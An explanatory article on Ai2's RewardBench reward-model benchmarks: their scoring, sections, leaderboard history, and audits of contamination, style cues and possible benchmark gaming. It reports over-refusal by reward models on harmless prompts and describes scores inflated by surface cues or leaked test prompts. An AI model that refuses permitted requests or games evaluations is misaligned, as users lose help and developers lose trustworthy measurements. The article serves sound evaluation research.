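# RewardBench, Ai2's benchmark and leaderboard for reward models

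## What RewardBench measures and how the first version was built

RewardBench is a public test and leaderboard for reward models, which developers use to grade a language model's answers during training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, launched it in March 2024 and released a harder second version in June 2025. In the first version, a reward model does one narrow task almost 3,000 times. It scores two answers to the same prompt, one of them labelled better, and passes if it gives the better one the higher score.

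A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number meant to reflect how good the reply is. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, so developers show people two replies, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choice. They usually start from a copy of the language model itself, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on these comparisons.

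Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. They generally also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because training without one tends to produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

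Best-of-N sampling is simpler and involves no further training. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. With either method, an error in the reward model carries over into the answers users see.

### From two rewards to a preference

The usual bridge between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

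P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. Only the difference, 1.5, matters, and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.82. In training, each pair has a chosen answer, the one the annotator preferred, and a rejected one, and the developer minimizes

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the training step barely changes the rewards. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the training step makes a much larger change, raising B's reward and lowering A's. Adding ten to both rewards would not change the loss, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. RewardBench therefore checks only which of the two responses gets the higher score, regardless of the size of the gap.

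Many entries on the leaderboard are not reward models in this sense. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, but it leaves an implicit reward behind. The reasoning starts from RLHF with a drift penalty of strength β, for which the best possible policy is known: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

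r(A) = β × (log π(A) − log πref(A) + log Z)

Here π(A) is the probability the trained model gives answer A after the prompt, πref(A) is the same for the reference model (the model before DPO), and Z is the rescaling factor. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. That leaves each answer's log-ratio, which is the trained model's log-probability minus the reference model's. If the trained model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B −30, and the reference model gives them −45 and −32, the log-ratios are 5 and 2. A wins, even though the trained model still considers B far more probable.

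The reference model is needed for accurate scoring. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) also compared raw probabilities without it. All 14 models they list scored lower overall, by 4.5 to 18 points, partly because every extra word piece in an answer adds another negative log-probability. Using a similar but wrong reference model reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. This is a practical problem because some developers do not clearly document which reference model they used.

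A generative judge is an ordinary language model that reads the prompt and both answers, then writes which one is better, often with its reasons. It doesn't give each answer a score, so it gets a win when it picks the chosen answer. Ai2's *RewardBench* code repository has a separate script for each of the three kinds of model, and all three kinds appear in one ranking.

### Why Ai2 wanted a new test

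At the start of 2024, developers published many evaluations of language models trained with RLHF but very few of the reward models used to train them. To test reward models, researchers mostly reused held-out parts of older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's Learning to Summarize. Lambert and colleagues point out that annotators disagreed so often in these datasets that the highest accuracy a model can reach is somewhere between 60 and 70%. A reward model that scores 66% might therefore be close to perfect or mediocre. Newer training datasets, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, had no test set. The remaining option was to run the whole RLHF process and inspect the resulting policy, which was expensive.

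Ai2 instead collected pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Lambert and colleagues argue that a good reward model should be right on such pairs 100% of the time, so a low score points to a fault in the model rather than disagreement among annotators. This argument depends on the quality of the pairs.

Nathan Lambert, Valentina Pyatkin and ten colleagues built RewardBench, most of them at Ai2, with others at the University of Washington and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Ai2 published the launch post, *RewardBench*, on March 20, 2024, with results for over 30 models. The June 2024 version of the paper reported results for more than 80.

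### The four sections and the Prior Sets

The core of the test is 2,985 pairs in four sections. Most of the material comes from existing evaluation sets, which the team re-paired and checked by hand.

**Chat** (358 pairs) is the easy section. The AlpacaEval pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, for instance GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B. One subset controls for length by pairing two models of unequal quality whose answers both average just under 1,800 characters. In the other two AlpacaEval subsets, the chosen answers are at least about three times as long as the rejected ones, so a reward model that simply favored long answers would do well there. The remaining pairs come from MT Bench, where GPT-4 had rated answers out of ten. Each pair matches an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, or an answer rated 9 with one rated between 2 and 5.

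One MT Bench prompt supplies a paragraph about the Amazon and asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" appears seven times, so both answers are wrong. The chosen one is closer, but the pair is not quite as clear-cut as the design requires.

**Chat Hard** (456 pairs) has 37 MT Bench pairs with closer ratings, 7 or 8 against 5 or 6. The other 419 come from LLMBar, a set built largely to fool generative judges. In its largest subset, the rejected answer is a reply to a different but closely related instruction. In other subsets, GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer, either by answering a similar instruction or by being deliberately unhelpful. In an invented example, the prompt asks for three reasons to learn the violin, the chosen answer lists three plain reasons, and the rejected answer is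 a polished guide to learning the violin. A reward model that has mostly learned to favour fluent style would prefer the rejected answer.

**Safety** (740 pairs) tests whether a reward model favors harmful answers or needless refusals. In 490 pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal or some other harmless reply, and the rejected answer goes along with a dangerous or offensive request. The team took many of those harmful answers from an uncensored variant of the Mistral 7B model. The other 250 pairs come from a dataset named XSTest and use prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Here the chosen answer helps, and the rejected answer is always a full or partial refusal. For example, one prompt asks how best to describe an assassination in a book the user is writing, and the chosen answer offers advice on setting, pacing and aftermath. Because of the mix of pairs, a reward model that always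 scored the refusal higher would still get about two thirds of the section right.

**Reasoning** (1,431 pairs) is mostly code. The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems in each of six languages. Each pair contains a working solution and a buggy one, often differing by only a word or a symbol. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might have a "less than" sign where it needs "greater than". The 447 math pairs match a reference solution with a wrong answer from a version of GPT-4, taken from OpenAI's PRM800K data. Because only the wrong math solutions are machine-written, a reward model could separate them from the reference solutions partly by style. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in this section may carry such spurious cues.

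The first version had a fifth component, the **Prior Sets**, which contained about 17,200 comparisons from four of the older preference collections. RewardBench was meant to improve on collections like these, but the team kept them for continuity with earlier work. It gave them half weight because it judged the data noisy and the tasks ill defined. Some reward models had also been trained on the matching training data, which inflated their scores on this component.

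### Working out the overall score

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the chosen answer scores higher, and guessing gives 50%. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, math and code each make up half of the section score, despite the larger number of code pairs. The Prior Sets score is the plain average of the four collections. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues announced on May 29, 2024, serves as a worked example:

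| Component | Pairs | Weight | ArmoRM's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 1 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | 1 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | 0.5 | 74.3 |

The four full-weight scores add up to 363.2. Adding half of 74.3 gives 400.35, and dividing by the total weight of 4.5 gives 89.0. A section's weight doesn't depend on how many pairs it contains, so one Chat pair affects the overall score about five and a half times as much as one code pair.

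Later papers may give a different total for ArmoRM, for two reasons. The first is that Ai2 stopped counting the Prior Sets. Some models had no results on them, and the leaderboard code, which Lambert maintained under the account name natolambert, averaged those models over the other four sections. Prior Sets scores tended to be low, so models without them had an advantage. Haoxiang Wang complained in *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, that this put ArmoRM behind a rival that it beat on the four main sections, where ArmoRM averaged 90.8. Lambert replied that the Prior Sets were now off by default. The change must date from the summer of 2024, because it came after ArmoRM's release and, according to the leaderboard's *Commit History*, before a correction made that September.

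The second reason is that correction. Until September 9, 2024, the code swapped the sizes of the two XSTest subsets, as natolambert noted in *Update src/constants.py*. This gave too much weight to prompts that call for a refusal and too little to prompts that only sound alarming. With the correct sizes, ArmoRM's Safety score falls from 92.2 to 90.5 and its four-section average from 90.8 to 90.4.

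Together, the two changes explain discrepancies that might otherwise look like a different model or a failed replication. Totals from different papers are comparable only if both use the same formula. Lambert and colleagues gave Ai2's Tülu 2 70B a Safety score of 83.9 and a total of 76.1. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) lists 84.5 and 79.1, which are the scores for the same answers with the subset sizes corrected and the Prior Sets left out. The conference version of the benchmark paper, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), still lists ArmoRM's old score of 89.0.

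These details don't address a larger gap, which is that reward models are used to produce better answers, but RewardBench tests them on answers that other models or people had already written. At launch, Ai2 listed the link between reward model scores and the quality of the resulting policies as future work. Three months later, Lambert and colleagues called it "a crucial next step" and reported that first experiments with best-of-N sampling and PPO were under way.

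## How reward models ranked on the first version, and what audits of it found

The best score on the first RewardBench rose from 81.5 in March 2024 to about 95 by 2025. Most of that gain came from one section, Chat Hard. Several audits, some by the leaderboard's maintainers or developers of top-ranked models, suggested that scores had risen faster than the reward models had improved.

### The top of the leaderboard

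Starling-RM-34B, from a group at Berkeley, led at launch. Lambert and colleagues reported an overall score of 81.5, when the Prior Sets still made up a fifth of the total. It averaged about 84 on the four main sections. By June 2024, ArmoRM led with 89.0 overall and 90.8 on the four main sections.

The chipmaker Nvidia overtook it that same month with a 340-billion-parameter reward model that scored 92.0 (NVIDIA, *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, then reached 93.8 with a much smaller model (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward*, 2024). On October 1, 2024, Nvidia was back in first place among more than 140 models with a new model that scored 94.1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's training. By the end of the month, Skywork had retrained its own model and reached 94.3.

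| Date | Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 59.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 84.0 |
| June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| by September 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
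| October 1, 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, retrained | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Models nearly solved the Chat section on the first day, and no later leader did much better on it than Starling. Chat Hard rose by 31 points between the first row and the last, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain in the average. Progress was slow after October 2024. The best earlier models listed in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) are INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, from the developer INF, at 95.1 and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 95.0.

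### What the early rankings revealed

Fifteen of the top 20 models at launch were DPO models, partly because developers had released more of them. The other five were classifiers, the ordinary kind of reward model, trained to output a number. DPO models did best on Chat Hard, where two Qwen1.5 chat models from Alibaba, ranked 18th and 19th overall, scored around 70%, while the classifier Starling-RM-34B scored below 60%. Classifiers did better on the Prior Sets. Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4 and UltraRM-13B scored 77.2, while Ai2's DPO model Tülu 2 70B scored 52.8 and the two Qwen models scored worse than random guessing.

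UltraRM was one of the models trained on data matching the Prior Sets. The models also differed in base model and training data, and Lambert and colleagues did not claim to know which of these differences mattered. DPO models later fell behind, and by October 2024 Liu and colleagues described them as generally weaker than classifiers and generative judges.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia ran a more controlled comparison of judges and classifiers, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model throughout. It scored 84.0 as a judge with no extra training and 88.1 after they trained it to write a justification before its verdict. The versions they trained to output numbers scored between 91.5 and 94.1.

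The Safety section separated reward models by how they treated refusals. Starling-RM-34B preferred the refusal on 97.4% of the XSTest prompts that call for one, and the helpful answer on 93.6% of those that only sound alarming. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat tended to favor refusals for both kinds of prompt, choosing correctly on 87.0% of the first and only 16.8% of the second. UltraRM-13B tended to favor answering, and got 94.8% of the harmless prompts right but only 18% of the pairs with dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and UltraRM-13B would probably push a policy in opposite directions, but their mediocre Safety scores, 66.1 and 54.3, do not show this.

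On parts of Chat Hard, even the leader, Starling-RM-34B, scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was right on 91% of the ordinary LLMBar pairs but on only 31.3% of the 134 pairs in which the rejected answer replies to a closely related instruction. Another model, zephyr-7b-gemma, scored 17.4% on a similar subset. Scores this low mean that a reward model was relying on some feature that favored the wrong answer, most likely surface polish.

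### Reporting a score and choosing by it

One way developers used RewardBench was to report a score for a finished model. In its June 2024 report, Nvidia presented its reward model's score of 92.0 as evidence of the quality of its base model, data and training method. Nvidia also used the reward model to rank and filter synthetic training data, which made up over 98% of the data for aligning its language model.

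Other teams used RewardBench scores to make decisions about training. Wang and colleagues compared their training methods by score, combined the ones that worked best, and used the resulting reward model for RLHF. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its language model as a generative judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists scores of 87.0 for a single verdict and 89.6 for a majority vote over six. DeepSeek cites this result as its reason for using the model, with voting, to provide feedback on open-ended questions during the model's own training.

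Skywork also compared loss functions this way. The standard Bradley-Terry loss scored 93.8, and seven alternatives scored between 87.6 and 93.7. The 0.1-point gap between the standard loss and the best alternative means very little, because one or two Chat pairs can move the average by that much. Lambert and colleagues noted that the benchmark had no formal error bars.

Skywork filtered its data further and got models that scored up to 96.8, higher than any in the table above, but decided not to release them until it had tested them more in its own RLHF pipeline. Liu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected "overfitting or genuinely improved reward signals".

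For *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta and MIT picked ten leading models from the RewardBench ranking and checked whether the models made the same choices after small changes to the test. reWordBench is one of three tests that reuse the first version's prompts, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). The others are M-RewardBench, which is multilingual, and *RM-Bench* (2024), which varies the style and length of the answers.

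Other benchmarks use the RewardBench name but not its data. *BaseReward* (2025) reports a second-best result on Multimodal RewardBench, a test for reward models that also handle images. Nvidia's *AceMath* (2024) introduces AceMath-RewardBench for mathematics, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers reward models for long research reports.

### High scores that did not carry over

By 2025, parts of RewardBench were close to saturation, the point at which leading models score too high for a test to separate them. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that leading judges already agreed with the labels on close to 100% of pairs in some subsets, so they built harder pairs of their own.

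The Skywork team (Liu and colleagues, 2025) then compared the RewardBench scores of 31 of the best open reward models with the models' average scores on seven newer benchmarks. Across the whole range, models with higher RewardBench scores tended to have higher averages. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the averages sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same.

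In their main table, LDL-Reward scored 95.0 on RewardBench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 84.2, but LDL-Reward averaged lower on the six other tests, at 67.0 against 68.5. INF-ORM, also at the top of RewardBench with almost the same score, averaged 70.2 on the other tests, about three points more than LDL-Reward.

Of the top 20 models on the leaderboard, 16 were built directly or indirectly on the same model, from Skywork's first series, or trained on very similar data. Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in a survey that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. The survey opens a paper that introduces Skywork's next series, so they had an interest in finding stagnation, though their criticism applies to models descended from their own work.

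### Test prompts in the training data

Many of the ranked models share training data, so one flawed dataset can affect a large part of the ranking. In the autumn of 2024, Lambert found that Skywork's training set of about 80,000 preference pairs overlapped with RewardBench. He published the details and his script under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

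The script compares prompts but not answers. It breaks every test prompt and training prompt into all its runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words, then counts the runs that a test prompt shares with a training prompt. One shared run counts as a match. The strongest match, a long request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, had an overlap score of 2,128, which suggests a near-copy.

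Grouped by section, the matches are:

| Part of RewardBench | Matches | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 358 |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 456 |
| Safety | 65 | 740 |
| Reasoning, math | 233 | 447 |
| Reasoning, code | 297 | 984 |

The matches total 673, or more than a fifth of the test. The number of distinct prompts may be somewhat lower, because the published script searches six sources within the training set separately and adds the results, so a test prompt with matches in two sources counts twice. The code figure also looks worse than it is. Each of the six programming languages has between 44 and 53 matches, which suggests that the same fifty or so problems appear in all six.

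The overlap seems to have been accidental. Most of the affected training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write the user message itself. Nathan Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts and that Llama then reproduced them. Some had been in circulation for a while, because part of LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. He had not traced the individual prompts, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

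Lambert added a warning on the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the dataset, and released a cleaned copy. Skywork made its own cleaned version by removing the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, which cut the number of flagged training prompts from 5,402 to 445. With the same script, Liu and colleagues found even more flagged prompts, 15,349, in Preference 700K, an older collection that many developers had used.

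A match does not show that a reward model has seen the test answers. In Skywork's data, the shared prompts came with different answers, which Llama generated and ArmoRM scored. Some matches may also be accidental, since two unrelated math problems can begin with the same eight words, such as "What is the smallest positive integer such that".

Skywork's retraining experiment is the best evidence on whether the overlap inflated scores, and it showed no inflation. With the cleaned data, the larger model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one's from 92.5 to 93.1. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suspected that many of the deleted pairs contained preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels.

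This doesn't fully rule out contamination. Skywork was testing its own product, and it compared only two models. Cleaning the preference data also cannot remove anything the base model learned earlier. If Meta did train Llama 3.1 on these prompts, Skywork's smaller model, which is built on Llama 3.1, may have been exposed to them before its reward training began.

### Style cues in the math pairs

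The math subset's correct solutions, written by humans, also differ in style from its wrong ones, written by GPT-4. People skip steps, so the correct solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. This would be a problem even if no model had ever seen the prompts. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* and built an alternative named RewardMATH.

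RewardMATH uses the same kind of problems but has GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution, so that a machine has written all the candidates. It also sets the correct solution against nine wrong ones from various models, and a reward model passes only if it scores the correct one above all nine. *AceMath* lists results on both tests:

| Model | RewardBench math (%) | RewardMATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 |
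| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |

Part of the drop comes from the format, because beating nine wrong answers is harder than beating one, but this can explain only a small part of ArmoRM's fall. On RewardBench, ArmoRM failed 1.3% of the comparisons. If it failed each of the nine comparisons in RewardMATH at that rate, it would miss at most 9 × 1.3 = 11.7% of the problems and score at least 88%. It scored 20.5%, so the solutions must have been much harder for it to tell apart. That could be due to the missing style cue, more convincing wrong answers, or both.

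The order of the models also changed. Of the 11 models in the AceMath comparison, ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench math score and the third-lowest RewardMATH score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which grades solutions step by step, ranked higher on RewardMATH than on RewardBench math. The AceMath paper suggests that the short human solutions lacked the reasoning steps it grades. If so, the style difference hurt some reward models and helped others.

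Wu and colleagues isolated one such cue without changing the number of answers. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its final result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution always puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and kept the mathematics the same, the reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above guessing, so they were not relying on the box alone.

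This was one of 28 changes they tried, which included typos, paraphrases and extra spaces around punctuation. Of the seven classifiers they tested, the one that scored highest on the original pairs lost its lead with 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes were deliberately unfair, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code, but accuracy also dropped with ordinary noise.

*RM-Bench* includes a harder condition, in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.2 on RewardBench's Reasoning section, but in that condition it was right on 28.4% of the math comparisons and 30.7% of the code comparisons.

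## RewardBench 2: a harder test and its rankings

*RewardBench 2*, by Saumya Malik and six colleagues, describes Ai2's second version of the benchmark, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Models that led the first version scored about 20 points lower on the second. LDL-Reward, for example, fell from 95.0 to 72.5.

### Three changes in the design

The first version took most of its prompts from public evaluation sets, and some of those prompts later turned up in training data. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. They come from WildChat, a project that collects such conversations with the users' consent. Malik and colleagues also compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. They did this partly because developers want a reward model's score to predict how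 well a language model will do on those tests after training. If RewardBench 2 shared prompts with the tests, a correlation between the scores might come from the shared prompts alone.

In all but one domain, each prompt now has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and a reward model must score the correct one above all three. Guessing therefore gives 25% instead of 50%. The format makes the test harder, but it explains only part of the drop in scores. LDL-Reward got about 5% of the comparisons wrong on the first version. At the same error rate, with three comparisons per prompt, it would get at most 15% of prompts wrong and score at least about 85. It scored 72.5, so the material must be harder too.

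The answers come from 20 language models, plus a few human writers. Malik and colleagues had found that reward models rate text from their own base model slightly higher. They had many reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Ai2's Tülu each ranked answers from their own family higher than the other reward models did. If one family had written most of the answers, the test would have favored reward models built on that family.

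### The six domains

**Factuality** (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model can detect false statements. Some of the incorrect answers contain mistakes that language models made unprompted. The others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors, such as an invented scoring rule in an explanation of cricket. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed. Reward models were worse at detecting the unprompted mistakes than the inserted ones.

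**Precise Instruction Following** (160 prompts) adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as answering without the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checks which answers meet the constraint. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so that a reward model doesn't have to weigh an excellent answer that breaks the constraint against a poor one that meets it. The team also removed constraints that made the writing worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

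**Math** (183 prompts) ranges from school geometry to college calculus. The team sampled five answers from each of several models and treated the most common result as correct. Automatic grading was unreliable on these open-ended questions, so people checked every item. One prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees, and all three incorrect answers call it obtuse.

**Safety** (450 prompts) adapts CoCoNot, an existing dataset on when a model should decline a request. The team left out categories on which developers disagree, including questions about subjective matters, and checked every example by hand. Recent models rarely gave the wrong kind of answer, so the team used weak or deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to collect enough wrong answers. Malik and colleagues describe each item as one noncompliant answer against three compliant ones. If every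 item follows this format, a reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well here, but it would have lost points on the first version's harmless XSTest prompts.

**Focus** (495 prompts) uses the LLMBar method from Chat Hard, with a language model slightly changing each prompt. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the incorrect answers discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The team checked this method but not every item, and it only spot-checked Factuality. The labels for Focus and Factuality, which make up just over half of the test, therefore depend largely on an automated procedure.

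### How Ties works

**Ties** (102 prompts) covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The team wrote these prompts itself, with help from AI models. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It should also separate right from wrong more strongly than it separates one right answer from another. Two invented reward models show the difference:

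| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (correct) | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Violet (correct) | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest correct minus highest incorrect | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest correct minus lowest correct | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Both models meet the first condition, because even violet scores higher than brown. Only Model A meets the second, since 2.1 is larger than 0.9. With Model B, a policy would gain 0.6 by changing its answer from brown to violet but 3.4 by changing it from violet to red, so RLHF would mostly teach it to say "red".

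The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two conditions, according to Ai2's leaderboard. It is the only score in either version that depends on the size of a reward difference. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt affects it almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge with two methods and kept the better result. The judge either picked the best of the four answers or rated each one separately from 1 to 10. Ratings often produced draws, and a correct answer that shared first place with one other earned half a point.

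### The rankings

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, led the June 2025 paper with 77.2. Two LMUnit models from the company Contextual AI, which break a request down into separate checks, soon reached 80.5 and 82.1. Skywork then released Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.1 and still leads the table in the 2026 revision of the paper. The machine learning conference ICLR accepted *RewardBench 2* for 2026, and its website lists the paper under a different name, *RewardEval*. These are some of the revised results, with the domains ordered from hardest to easiest for the models shown:

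| Model | Average | Precise IF | Math | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
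| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.5 | 35.0 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 91.3 | 92.2 |

Precise Instruction Following is the weakest domain for every model here, with LDL-Reward only ten points above guessing. The averages also hide large differences between models in individual domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Skywork's model by 12 points on Math but loses by 18 on Focus. Gaps this large support Nathan Lambert's advice to VentureBeat, in *Your AI models are failing in production*, to choose by the "dimensions that matter most" to the user.

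Small differences in the average mean little. A rough calculation from the number of prompts in each domain gives the average a standard error of about one point, and most of that error comes from the three smallest domains.

On RewardBench 2, Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model trained on data that overlapped with the first RewardBench scored 75.8, and the one trained on the cleaned data scored 75.3. The corresponding 8-billion-parameter models scored 73.1 and 71.8. If the overlap had inflated the original models' scores on the first version, they should have lost ground to the cleaned models on a test with new prompts. Instead, they scored slightly higher, by margins that could be chance. This agrees with Skywork's retraining experiment, in which the overlap seemed to make little difference.

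### What raises a score

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to see what affects scores on the benchmark. Training data changed a model's scores in individual categories more than its average. The same Tülu model scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality when trained on the older Skywork data, and 71.3 and 74.3 when trained on Ai2's Tülu data. Training on both datasets raised the average to 68.2, from 66.7 with Skywork's data alone and 63.5 with Tülu's.

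The starting model also affected scores. With both datasets combined, the best reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the best one built on Meta's chat version scored 72.8. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did especially well on Math, where some beat 70-billion-parameter ones. Training for two passes over the data sometimes helped, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

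Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 17 of these models on the two versions and found a correlation of 0.97. Three of the 17 were very poor models trained on reversed labels, and such outliers push a correlation up. Without them it is still about 0.90, so the new test ranks ordinary reward models much as the old one did. The rankings differ more at the top. LDL-Reward beat Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model by about one point on the first version and trailed it by about four on the second.

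### Zhilin Wang's objection

Skywork's new model came first on all seven benchmarks its developer reported, which made Zhilin Wang suspicious. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (July 2025), he argued that a test with published prompts and answers is too easy to game. Wang was the lead author of Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference paper, so he knew the field well and had a rival model in it.

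Liu and colleagues had trained the new series on 26 million preference pairs. They selected these from 40 million public ones, using human labels to guide language-model judges. An experimental version, marked 40M, also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed and scored even higher, 86.5 on RewardBench 2. Skywork did not release the data.

Wang thought the results looked too good. The 40M model scored 96% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 86%. It also came close to a leading reasoning model on JudgeBench, a test of hard knowledge, math and coding questions, although it processes each answer once and doesn't write out any reasoning. Even with identical training data, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model beat its Qwen-based one by about 10 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. Wang suggested that Llama and the preference data might both have contained traces of the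 tests. A filter for shared word sequences would miss a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question with reordered options.

Wang couldn't inspect the data, so he looked for an indirect sign. All 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. The answers still gave their chosen letter elsewhere, so a reward model that judged their content should have scored about the same.

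| Skywork reward model | Original (%) | Instruction removed (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

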